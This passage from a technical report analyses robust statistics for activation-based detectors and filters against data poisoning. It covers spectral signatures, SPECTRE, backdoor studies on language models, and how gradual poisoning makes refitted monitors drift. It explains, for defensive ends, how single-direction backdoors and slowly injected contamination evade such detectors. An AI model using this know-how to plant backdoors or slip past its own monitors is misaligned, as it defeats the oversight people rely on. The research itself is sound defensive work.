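3. Otherwise, measure how far each example lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are far more examples than a Gaussian tail allows.
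4. Remove the examples beyond that distance, or reduce their weights, and go back to the first step.

The algorithm also removes some good examples. For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and Kane prove that it can choose the cutoff so that at least two thirds of the removed examples are bad, which limits how many good ones it removes in total. Another version removes examples at random, with a higher probability for those farther out, and works under weaker assumptions.

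With on the order of p/ε² examples, the remaining error in the mean is of order

ε √log(1/ε)

The dimension affects how much data the algorithm needs, but not this error. For 5% contamination, the error expression equals 0.087, compared with 4.2 for the coordinatewise median, and the sample size p/ε² is about 1.6 million. The 0.087 and the 1.6 million leave out constants that could be large. More data can't remove the error entirely. An adversary can make two Gaussians whose means differ by about ε produce identical data by contaminating each of them, so every method has an error of at least order ε.

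Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, tested the filter with 10% contamination in 100 to 400 dimensions. Its error was almost the same as that of the mean of the clean points alone, while the errors of simple pruning and the geometric median grew with the dimension. A naive implementation often removed no outliers, so they adjusted the cutoff until the filter discarded roughly the expected share of bad data. A developer who doesn't know that share would have to guess it.

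They also tried genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, whose two main directions of variation roughly reproduce a map of Europe. Added noise destroyed the map and the filter restored it, but the filter also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey.

### Why the mean is the easy part

The bound for the mean assumes the clean data has the same known variance in every direction. Whitening the data would satisfy this assumption, but it requires the clean data's covariance, which the developer doesn't have.

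Without this assumption, the guarantee is weaker. If the developer knows only that no direction has a standard deviation above σ, the error is of order σ√ε, or about 0.22σ at 5% contamination. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2021) shows that the amount of data needed for this depends on the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. If a few directions dominate the activations, the effective rank can be much smaller than 4,096. But the error can still be large in Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the standard deviation in each direction. Along a direction with a standard deviation of σ/100, an error of 0.22σ is 22 standard deviations.

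An error in the covariance can also do more damage than one in the mean. If the covariance were correct, even the coordinatewise median's error of 4.2 would add only about 18 to a normal input's average squared distance of 4,096, raising the false positive rate from 2.5% to about 4%. But an inflated variance along an attack's direction can hide the attack completely.

Filtering also works for the covariance, but it has to examine products of pairs of coordinates instead of single coordinates. The algorithm looks for a quadratic function of the activations whose variance is too high, and computing that variance involves fourth powers of the data. The full corresponding matrix for 4,096 dimensions would have about 280 trillion entries. Memory limits kept the 2018 covariance experiments to 100 dimensions or fewer.

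The theory requires on the order of p²/ε² independent examples. For p = 4,096 and ε = 5%, that is about 7 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Storing that many activation vectors at 16 bits per number would take about 55 terabytes. A busy service could collect billions of token vectors, but vectors from the same conversation are not independent.

Processing the examples as they arrive saves memory but requires even more data. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives a single-pass version of the filter that never stores the dataset. It needs on the order of p²/ε² examples for the mean alone and p⁴/ε² for the covariance, or about 10¹⁷ here.

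### Could a better algorithm need less data?

Much of the 7 billion examples is needed for accuracy rather than robustness. The guarantee limits the combined error over all entries of the whitened covariance matrix, and making that error small takes on the order of p² examples even when the data is clean. A developer might accept a weaker guarantee, such as knowing the variance along every direction to within 10%. With clean data, the number of examples needed for that grows only in proportion to p.

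Robust methods can achieve the same rate with unlimited computing time, but efficient ones probably can't. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, studied algorithms that use the data only through averages, a class that includes most known techniques. Their results imply that, at a fixed contamination fraction, such algorithms need nearly p² examples to run in a reasonable time. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) extends the evidence to sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family of optimisation methods. Both results apply only to particular classes of algorithms, so a different kind could still do better.

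Efficient robust estimation needs fewer examples when contamination is rare. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient method that estimates the variance in every direction to within 10% from roughly ε²p² + p examples, where ε is the contaminated fraction and p is the number of dimensions. Earlier efficient methods needed about εp². The paper also gives evidence that efficient algorithms can't do much better. When ε is well below 1/√p, which is about 1.6% for 4,096 dimensions, robustness adds almost nothing to the data needed.

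At 5% contamination the formula gives about 46,000 examples, but it omits constant factors that have a large effect. Even with 46,000 clean Gaussian examples, the ordinary covariance matrix overstates the variance in its worst direction by nearly 70%. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 1.7 million examples. The new algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest for now, because its running time is a polynomial whose exponent rises as the number of examples approaches the limit.

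### Contamination close to one half

Guarantees for filters usually assume that ε is below some small constant. Chen, Sridharan and Steurer (2024), in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares*, cover every share below one half. If the clean data has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, their efficient algorithm estimates the mean with an error of order

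σ √(ε / (1 − 2ε))

plus the usual sampling error. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Leaving out constants, the error is 0.24σ at 5% contamination, 1.4σ at 40% and 4.9σ at 49%. The corresponding expressions for two earlier filters that also tolerate almost 50% give 35σ and about 250σ at 49%.

For Gaussian data with a known covariance, the error in the estimated mean is only of order √log(1/(1 − 2ε)) when the contaminated fraction ε is near one half. This is about 2 at 49% contamination, close to the error of an ordinary median in one dimension. But the number of examples needed is a power of the dimension, and the exponent grows as ε approaches one half, so the requirement soon becomes impossible to meet with thousands of dimensions. These results also cover only the mean, so a Mahalanobis detector would still need a covariance estimate from another source.

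### How a large shift gets lost

Even if a developer obtains the exact covariance, normal inputs vary by chance in every direction, and the cutoff has to allow for the total. To be detected, an attack along a single direction must therefore outweigh the chance variation in all the others.

For an input that is otherwise average, a shift of δ standard deviations raises the squared distance from p to p + δ². It reaches the 97.5% cutoff at these values:

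| Dimensions | Cutoff on squared distance | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 19.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 129.6 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,089.5 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 4,275 | 13.4 |

When the number of dimensions p is large, a detector that measures every direction needs a shift of about 1.66 times the fourth root of p to catch half of all attacks, or about 13.3 when p is 4,096. A detector with the same false positive rate that measured only the affected direction would need a shift of 2.24, because it would avoid the noise from the other 4,095 directions.

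Having many dimensions makes spread-out changes easier to detect. A shift of only 0.21 standard deviations in each of the 4,096 directions also adds 179 to the squared distance, which brings an average input to the cutoff. Even with a robust fit, the detector could therefore easily flag a new language or topic but miss a backdoor that works through a single direction, even if it causes a large change there.

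### Fewer dimensions

Projecting the activations onto fewer directions before fitting the detector eases most of these problems. With 100 directions, the shift needed for detection falls from 13.4 to 5.4 standard deviations. At 5% contamination, p²/ε² falls from 7 billion to 4 million. The minimum covariance determinant needs about 500 examples instead of 20,480, and the highest possible breakdown point of an M-estimator rises to about 1%.

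The gain in detection depends on how much of the attack's shift the projection retains. In whitened units, 100 directions have to retain at least 16% of the squared shift to do better than all 4,096. Choosing the directions at random reduces the data needed but makes detection worse, because they would retain only 2.4% on average. The attack would then need a shift of about 35 standard deviations to be detected.

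Principal component analysis, the usual choice, keeps the directions in which the reference data varies most, so it can discard the deviations in low-variance directions that Mahalanobis distance is good at finding. In the two-dimensional example with a correlation of 0.8, input B at (2, −2) had a distance of 6.3 because it departed from the pattern in the narrow direction. If the detector keeps only the wide diagonal, B is projected onto the mean and scores zero, while the much more ordinary A still scores 2.1. Principal component analysis first drops the direction of least variance, which is where Boudt and colleagues placed their simulated outliers because contamination is hardest to detect there.

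Scoring the discarded part separately would catch B, but that score would again be diluted, this time across 3,996 directions. An attack confined to one of them would still need a shift of about 13.3 standard deviations to be detected. A developer could use known attacks to choose which directions to keep, but this would tie the detector to attacks of that kind.

Contamination can make it easier to choose which directions to keep. A large or distant group of bad examples adds variance along its own direction, so principal component analysis may keep a direction it would have dropped for clean data. SPECTRE, a defence that removes poisoned training examples, projects activations onto high-variance directions before fitting a robust covariance. A clean reference set has no such added variance to indicate where an attack will appear.

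## Can poisoned training examples be filtered out by their activations?

Filters based on activations can find nearly all the poisoned images in a training set if those images contain a trigger and make up about 1% or more of one class. There is little evidence that the same filters work for language models. A few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model, and some attacks use no trigger.

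In this setting, the attacker has tampered with the monitored model's own training data. The defender has no clean examples for comparison, so the training set must also serve as the reference set. But the defender has every poisoned example and can remove the backdoor by deleting them and retraining the model.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, designed a filter for image classifiers that later studies use as a baseline. It has five steps:

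1. Train the model on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each label, run its examples through the model, store their activations from one layer and subtract the mean.
3. Find the direction in which these activations vary most (the top singular direction), and score each example by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender expects.
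5. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.

The first step produces a backdoored model, which is useful because training makes the poison visible in its activations. If every picture of a plane with a grey pixel is labelled "bird", the pixel alone predicts the label, so the network learns to amplify it. The same procedure failed on raw pixels because ordinary pictures vary too much for the trigger to stand out.

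The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. When the attacker added 500 poisoned images to one label, the filter left at most seven of them. With 250, it usually left none or one, but it left 57 in the worst run. Before filtering, the backdoor in that run worked on only 74% of triggered images. Retraining after filtering still cut this to 2%, close to the 1.2% error rate of a model trained on clean data. The runs with the most poisoned images left were mostly those with weaker backdoors, which fits the idea that the network has to learn a trigger before it can be detected in the activations.

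The filter also worked on a more varied class. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets", it left at most six poisoned images in any run. But they reported results for the layer where the filter had removed the most poison on average, which a defender couldn't identify without knowing which images were poisoned.

### How far apart the groups must be

The filter needs the direction of greatest variance to point towards the poisoned examples. Suppose that a share ε of the examples with one label is poisoned, and that the mean activations of the clean and poisoned examples differ by a vector Δ. Let σ be an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the filter can separate the groups if

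‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Clean and poisoned examples are separated here if some cutoff along the top direction has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples within it.

The proof uses the same extra variance that causes masking. Mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ, which is nearly 6σ² at the threshold. Clean data has a variance of at most σ² in any direction, so the direction of greatest variance must be fairly close to Δ. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for data of any shape, then limits how many clean examples can lie as far out as the poisoned ones.

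The required distance grows quickly as poisoning becomes rarer:

| Poisoned share | Distance between means that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8σ |
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |

These figures assume unlimited data. For a finite training set, the constant rises from 6 to 10, which gives 14σ at 5% and 100σ at 0.1%. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical clean example lies at most about 64σ from the clean mean, so at 0.1% the average poisoned example would have to be farther from the clean mean than a typical clean example is.

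The filter can work with smaller distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the distance it needs can still grow as 1/√ε. For example, if the clean data varies very little along Δ but has a standard deviation of σ in some other direction, Δ becomes the direction of greatest variance only when ‖Δ‖ exceeds about σ/√ε, which is 4.5σ when ε is 5% and 32σ when it is 0.1%.

### 250 documents

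An attacker may need to poison a far smaller share of the training data than any in the table. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. The larger models were trained on more text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

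They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the safety training that normally follows. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one kind of backdoor.

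If documents follow the same proportions as tokens, the condition for spectral signatures requires the poisoned mean to be about 410σ from the clean mean for the smallest model and 1,900σ for the largest. In the largest model's data, a poisoned cluster 100σ from the clean mean would add only 0.016σ² to the variance along its direction, so the top singular direction would almost certainly point somewhere else.

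Labels make the problem easier for image classifiers. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images are about 5% of the images with the target label but only 0.5% of the whole training set. Without labels, the guarantee would require 35σ instead of 11σ. Text collected from the web has no such labels.

Rare poison can barely distort a covariance estimate, which helps the defender. At 0.00016% of the data, a group of identical poisoned examples could still have a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 600,000, while the usual cutoff in 4,096 dimensions is about 4,275. A filter that scored each document by its distance could therefore find them if their activations were far from the rest.

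False alarms also do less harm in filtering than in monitoring. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training set would contain about 155 million documents, and discarding one in a thousand would hardly matter. The filter could also miss some poisoned documents, since 100 were too few to plant the backdoor. The bigger drawback would be the compute needed to collect activations for the entire dataset and then train the model a second time.

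### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, kept the plan of training, filtering and retraining, but made the filter more sensitive. They found that poisoned images commonly differ from clean ones along directions in which clean activations vary little. The top singular direction then reflects ordinary differences between clean images, and the poison goes unnoticed. SPECTRE rescales the activations before it looks for unusual variance:

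1. **Project.** Take the activations for one label, subtract the mean and keep only the k directions of greatest variance. The CIFAR-10 activations have 4,096 coordinates and each label has only about 5,000 examples, too few for a robust covariance estimate in the full space.
2. **Estimate.** Use the filtering algorithm for robust means and covariances to estimate what the clean examples look like in these k dimensions.
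3. **Whiten.** Rescale all the examples, clean and poisoned, using the robust estimates. The clean examples now have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so a direction with much more variance probably contains poison.
4. **Score and remove.** Give each example a quantum entropy score and remove the highest-scoring ones, again 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples. Then retrain.

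The score in the last step uses the whitened vectors zᵢ and their combined second-moment matrix M = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ:

τᵢ = zᵢᵀ Q zᵢ / tr(Q), where Q = exp[ β(M − I) / (‖M‖ − 1) ]

Here I is the identity matrix, ‖M‖ is the largest variance in any direction, exp is the matrix exponential, and β controls how strongly the score weights high-variance directions. The name comes from the quantum entropy term in the optimisation problem that Q solves.

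The matrix Q gives each direction a weight. A direction with a variance of 1, as expected for clean data, gets a weight of 1. The direction with the greatest variance gets e^β, or about 55 at the recommended β = 4. If one direction out of 100 contained poison and the other 99 looked clean, that direction would get more than a third of the total weight, compared with 1% if all directions were weighted equally.

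At β = 0, all directions count equally, and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance under the robust fit, divided by k. As β grows without limit, the score approaches the squared distance along the top direction alone, as in spectral signatures. An intermediate β can detect poison spread over several directions without including the noise from all the others. A version of this score beat Mahalanobis distance in the Alice-and-Bob experiment.

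If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that contains the poison. If k is too large, the projection includes directions where the clean data is irregular, and the robust estimate fails. SPECTRE tries a range of values and picks the one with the highest average score, where scores are scaled using the examples it kept. Choosing k this way removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case, compared with 87% and 4% when k was fixed at 100. The same average score also correctly identified the attacker's target label in every test where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time.

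### Results on CIFAR-10

Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE against a trigger consisting of one coloured pixel, which made the model classify trucks as deer. They also tried a version designed to weaken the spectral signature. In that version, the attacker divides the poisoned images into groups, each with a different pixel, and uses all the pixels together once the model is deployed. The table shows how often the trigger worked after filtering and retraining:

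| Poisoned images | Trigger pixels | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 1 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 1 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 3 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| 125 | 3 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 0.0% |

When the trigger was a single pixel, spectral signatures failed to remove the backdoor when there were about 64 to 256 poisoned images, while SPECTRE removed it throughout that range. Fewer than 64 poisoned images barely created a backdoor. With 125, spectral signatures discarded clean pictures of deer and left the poisoned images, which then made up a larger share of the new training set.

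The failure at 250 images seems to contradict the earlier results, in which the same filter removed nearly all the poisoned examples at that level. The attacks differed, and the choice of layer may also have helped the filter in the earlier tests. This suggests that success against one trigger is weak evidence that a filter will work against another.

Some attacks use poisoned images whose labels are correct. A picture labeled "deer" does show a deer, but the attacker has made it hard to classify, so the network comes to rely on a small pattern in the corners. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in tests of these attacks, even when there were only 62, about 1.2% of the class. Spectral signatures found none of those 62.

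The choice of score affected the results too. The next table gives the number of poisoned images left after filtering:

| Poisoned images and trigger pixels | Distance only (β = 0) | Quantum entropy (β = 4) | Top direction only (β = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images, 1 pixel | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 250 images, 2 pixels | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| 62 images, 3 pixels | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The intermediate score was best or tied for best every time. The top direction alone worked badly when there was a lot of poison, because the poison's signature spread across several directions. Plain distance was worse when there was little poison, because most of the directions it measured contained only noise. In that case, even the best score failed to remove 30 poisoned images.

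All of these tests gave the filter the true number of poisoned images, which determined how many examples it removed. The researchers report that the results aren't sensitive to the factor of 1.5, but a real defender would have to guess the number of poisoned images.

### Why the whitening has to be robust

Whitening with the ordinary covariance is simpler than using a robust one, but it helps much less. In tests by Hayase and colleagues, SPECTRE, which uses the robust covariance, found 124 of 125 poisoned images with a single-pixel trigger. It found 51 with the ordinary covariance and none without whitening. When the 125 images instead used two faint wave patterns as triggers, SPECTRE found 124 with the robust covariance, and none with the ordinary covariance or without whitening.

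This happens because of masking. Whitening with the ordinary covariance also divides out the variance the poison adds. Every direction then has a variance of exactly 1, so the score can't use variance to single out any direction.

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, gave the first theoretical justification for robust whitening. (Federated learning trains one model on data from many participants, but the theorem also covers ordinary training.) They assume that clean and poisoned activations each follow a Gaussian distribution, and that the poisoned ones are more tightly packed. Let ρ be the Mahalanobis distance between the two means, measured with the clean covariance. Robust whitening followed by filtering works if

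ρ ≥ c·√(log(1/ε) + ξ)

where c is a constant and ξ, which is less than 1, is the variance of the poisoned examples relative to the clean ones. With probability of at least 90%, the filter then reduces the poisoned share from ε to some constant times εᵐ. The exponent m can be as large as the defender likes, but a larger m requires a larger c.

This condition depends much less on how rare the poison is. As the poisoned fraction falls from 5% to 0.1%, the square root of log(1/ε) rises only from 1.7 to 2.6, whereas the distance that guarantees success for spectral signatures rises sevenfold. The condition is also easier to meet because it compares the poisoned examples' distance with the clean data's spread in the direction of those examples, rather than in its widest direction.

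However, the theorem requires on the order of p²/ε³ examples in p dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 80 million examples for 100 dimensions and 5% poisoning, and 10 trillion for 0.1% poisoning. SPECTRE worked on CIFAR-10 with about 5,000 examples per label, so far fewer examples can be enough, but the theorem cannot explain that success. It also offers no practical guarantee when poisoning is very rare.

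The theorem does not show that ordinary whitening fails. Wang and colleagues show this with a separate example that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The clean data varies widely in every direction except one, and all the poisoned examples are at a single point along the narrow direction:

- Without whitening, the direction of greatest variance is almost at right angles to the poison. The poisoned examples land near the centre, and the filter removes only clean data.
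- With ordinary whitening, all directions look the same, so the top direction is effectively random. In many dimensions, it will almost certainly miss the poison.
- With robust whitening, the narrow direction is stretched to match the others, so the poison stands out along it.

Even a good filter usually misses some poisoned examples, and these can accumulate if a model is trained on new data over many rounds.

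### Evidence from language models

The evidence for language models is less encouraging, although the least favourable tests differ from the image experiments in important ways. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested filters on three small models that generate Python code from task descriptions. The attack has no trigger. It replaces secure code in the training set with insecure code that does the same job, and leaves the task description unchanged.

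Improta measured detection with F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned (precision) with the share of poisoned examples that the filter catches (recall). Spectral signatures scored at most 0.34, on the model CodeT5+ with 20% of the examples poisoned, where flagging every example would have scored 0.33. On another model, CodeBERT, only 3% of the flagged examples were poisoned, so picking examples at random would have worked better. Activation clustering, which divides the activations into two groups and treats one as suspect, scored at most 0.40. A conventional tool that scans code for known security flaws scored 0.70 without using activations.

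The test of spectral signatures had very little chance of working because it used the output of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the task description. The attacker had not changed the descriptions, so the encoder's output could not directly reflect whether the code was secure. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about activations computed from the code itself. The test of activation clustering was fairer because it used the model's last hidden layer. However, the models were small, the training set had only 1,200 examples, and Improta did not test SPECTRE.

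Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) did include SPECTRE in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday prompts briefly. They then deleted every answer that hinted at the target. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, when asked what an API is, the teacher answered "A software intermediary". Other models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the target.

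The attack survived 11 defences applied to the dataset, including spectral signatures, SPECTRE and having another model paraphrase every answer. But this doesn't show that SPECTRE fails on a poisoned model's activations. The researchers ran it on vectors from a separate sentence-embedding model, which had never trained on the poison and so wouldn't be expected to amplify it. By default, they also poisoned every example, so the dataset lacked the clean majority that robust statistics needs.

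The most favourable figures for language models come from a defender with clean data. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, assume that a user downloads a backdoored text classifier and has a small clean set but no access to the original training data. The detector combines two measurements:

- **Distance.** It selects the three layers that best separate the classes in the clean data, and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new input at each.
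- **Change between layers.** It takes the differences between the input's activations at successive layers and measures how far a single direction dominates them. This borrows from spectral signatures, but it describes one input's path through the network, not variation across a dataset.

The researchers tested the detector on BERT, BART, and versions of Llama and Qwen with about three billion weights, after poisoning 20% of the training data. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, the average AUROC was 0.98. The detector missed 6.3% of triggered inputs and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. Performance varied between tasks, and on Llama, with film reviews and a rare word as the trigger, the detector missed 32% of triggered inputs.

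DUP then fine-tunes the model to move away from its original answers on the flagged inputs while keeping its answers on clean ones correct. After this, the trigger worked at most 5.8% of the time on the film reviews. DUP offers a way to remove a backdoor without the training data, but it does not filter that data, and it needs clean examples to start. The detector's good results on text classification may not carry over to other tasks, since it did badly on the robots in *TMT*.

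A developer may also be able to detect that a model has been poisoned without identifying the poisoned examples. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares hidden states across an unlabelled set of prompts and re-expresses the difference with a sparse autoencoder. It detected contamination of 1% of the fine-tuning data with an AUROC of 1.000 across four model architectures, although the models' text showed no harmful behaviour until contamination exceeded 7.5%. The score applies to a whole version of the model, so it could justify discarding a fine-tuned model but would not identify which training examples to delete.

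People who download a finished model usually can't filter its training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) criticises earlier defences for assuming access to the poisoned training set. Its method trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then flags prompts on which the two models differ. Like DUP, this method examines prompts instead of training examples.

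### Do poisoned and clean examples separate?

All the filters assume that poisoned and clean examples produce different activations. Robust statistics can reveal a difference that ordinary statistics would miss, but they don't help if the activations don't differ.

There is good reason to expect poisoned examples that contain a trigger to have different activations. The model has to produce a different output when the trigger is present, so some part of its internal computation must depend on the trigger. Tran and colleagues argue that an undetectable attack would have to stop training from creating a spectral signature. SPECTRE's results support this, since it found poison that had seemed to leave no trace. DUP's results also suggest that triggers visibly change the activations of language models, at least in classifiers trained on data with 20% poisoning.

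The difference may still be too small to find. A model could represent a trigger along one direction out of thousands, and only at certain layers or tokens. *Watch the Weights* (2025) illustrates such difficulties with a case study of a language model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain a trigger. The paper compares 313 harmful prompts with 313 similarly worded harmless ones, and warns that real prompts would be noisier and more varied, making detection even harder.

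Poisoned examples without a trigger are probably harder to separate from clean ones by their activations. In *Phantom Transfer*, each answer carries at most a slight trace of the teacher's preference, and the student may learn it from thousands of answers together. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of clean text and four kinds of poisoned text. It chose the right category about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. An unsupervised filter has no labels to learn from, so it is unlikely to do better. The activations of a model that has already learned the preference might separate the examples better, but the experiment did not test this.

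So far, the attacks that are hardest to filter seem to need more poisoned data. The success of the *Phantom Transfer* attack depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. The backdoor that needed only 250 documents relied on a fixed phrase followed by gibberish, which should be much easier to distinguish from ordinary text. An attack that used very few poisoned documents and no obvious trigger would defeat the filters described here, but neither study demonstrates one.

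## What happens when a detector keeps learning from partly bad data?

Contamination that does little harm in one fit can do much more over a series of refits. A running mean drifts only a limited distance because clean data keeps pulling it back, but a covariance estimate can keep growing. A network that keeps training can slowly learn a backdoor even if its filters remove nearly all of the poisoned examples. Fitting a detector once and never updating it isn't a solution, because false alarms increase as users take up new topics and languages.

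### How far a running mean drifts

The simplest detector of this kind stores a centre c and accepts any point within a radius r of it. Each accepted point x then moves the centre slightly:

c ← c + (x − c)/n

The number n sets the length of the detector's memory. Suppose that honest points average to zero, and that a share ν of the incoming points always lies at the current edge in one direction, at c + r. A bad point moves the centre by r/n, and an honest point moves it back by c/n on average, so the expected change per point is

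[νr − (1 − ν)c] / n

The push stays constant while the pull grows with c. They balance when

c = rν / (1 − ν)

The centre therefore settles at 0.11r if 10% of the data is bad, and at r if half of it is. If the bad points had stayed at the original edge, it would have settled at 0.10r and 0.5r. It moves farther because the edge moves with it, which lets later bad points lie farther out.

A longer memory slows the drift but doesn't reduce how far the centre eventually moves. With 10% bad data and a memory of length n, the centre covers half that distance after about 0.77n points.

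Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove that no attack can push the average displacement beyond this limit, even if the attacker always knows the detector's current state. Their theorem assumes that each arriving point is bad with probability ν, independently of the others. It also assumes that honest points come from one fixed distribution, centred on the detector's starting point and lying entirely within its starting radius, and that the detector accepts every honest point, wherever the centre has moved.

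Assuming a fixed distribution is awkward, since developers refit a detector because honest data changes. The last assumption fails when the drift is large. At a displacement of r, the average honest point lies on the detector's edge, so the detector would reject many honest points, and they would no longer pull it back. The result for 50% contamination is therefore too optimistic.

A second theorem lets the detector reject honest points but adds a safeguard. If the false positive rate exceeds α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning. For honest data that is symmetric about its centre, the average displacement, measured in radii, is then at most

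[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With 10% bad data and a maximum false positive rate of 0.5%, the limit is 0.117, barely above the 0.111 of the simpler case.

If the attacker supplies all the incoming data, no legitimate points pull the centre back. The centre of a detector with a fixed memory moves one radius for every n points, where n is the size of its original dataset. If the detector never forgets, the centre moves only ln(1 + i/n) radii after i points, so moving it five radii takes about 147n points instead of 5n. However, a detector that never forgets also adapts very slowly to legitimate change.

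The limits closely matched results on real web traffic. Kloft and Laskov fitted the detector to ordinary web requests, described by their three-byte sequences, and tested 20 classes of software exploit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the formula predicts that an attacker who controls 5.5% to 15% of the traffic could get them accepted. For one exploit, the predicted share was 15.2%, and the simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. An attacker would struggle to supply that share of a busy site's traffic, but a Mahalanobis detector can fail at much smaller shares.

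### When the covariance is refitted too

A Mahalanobis detector that updates its covariance also changes its unit of distance, which can remove the limit on drift. In the detector with 4,096 dimensions and a cutoff of 4,275 on the squared distance, an input can lie up to k = 13.4 standard deviations from the mean along one direction and still pass, if its squared distance in the other directions is average.

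Suppose that a share ν of each new batch lies just inside that boundary. The detector accepts these examples, so they enter the next fit and raise the variance along their direction. The next batch can then lie farther out and still pass. Ignoring chance variation in the other directions, the accepted distance eventually settles at

k / √(1 − ν(1 + k²))

in units of the clean data's standard deviation. With 0.1% bad data this is 14.8, hardly more than at the start. With 0.5% it is about 44. Above 0.55% there is no limit, and with 1% bad data the accepted distance grows from 13.4 to 22, 33, 46, 64 and 87 over five refits.

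The threshold of 0.55% is the same as for a spread-out cluster that enters the reference set all at once. Removing flagged examples before each refit therefore only delays the damage, because the flags come from the poisoned detector.

Kloft and Laskov's safeguard wouldn't help here, because the extra variance makes normal inputs look slightly more normal, so false alarms don't increase. Comparing each new covariance with the previous one would be more useful, since 1% contamination nearly triples the variance along the attack's direction at the first refit. But a popular new topic could have the same effect.

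### Poisoned traffic monitors

Researchers found this weakness in computer network detectors well before anyone applied similar methods to language models. Engineers wanted them to catch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detectors used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main directions of variation in traffic across the links of an internet backbone. They treated those directions as normal and flagged any measurement with too much traffic outside them.

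An attacker who adds variable traffic along a route before an attack can make PCA treat variation along that route as normal. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested this on data from Abilene, a research network with 12 main sites. After a week of poisoning that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, the share of attacks the detector missed rose from 4% to 24%. Keeping more principal components did not help.

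Gradual poisoning needed less extra traffic at any one time. An increase of 5% from week to week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. Each week's detector was trained from scratch on data that excluded anything the previous week's detector had flagged. This didn't prevent the drift, because compromised detectors were filtering the data used to train the next ones.

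*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposed a robust version of PCA as a remedy. It searches for the directions with the largest median absolute deviation instead of the largest standard deviation, and measures from a robust centre. The usual cutoff formula badly underestimated the spread of normal scores under the robust fit, so the paper replaced it with one that assumes a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution and estimates its centre and width from medians.

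Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, reports that an ordinary detector and a robust one performed about equally well with clean data. Poisoning with 10% extra traffic greatly worsened the ordinary detector's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms, but only slightly worsened the robust detector's. This is good evidence that robust estimation can help against deliberate poisoning, at least with 54 link measurements.

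The tests of gradual poisoning are less realistic. Rubinstein and colleagues had to simulate weeks of stable traffic, because real traffic changed so much that ordinary PCA worked inconsistently from week to week, even without an attack. They note that it is hard for a detector to distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. A robust fit doesn't solve this problem, since it may also reject a legitimate change that has only just begun.

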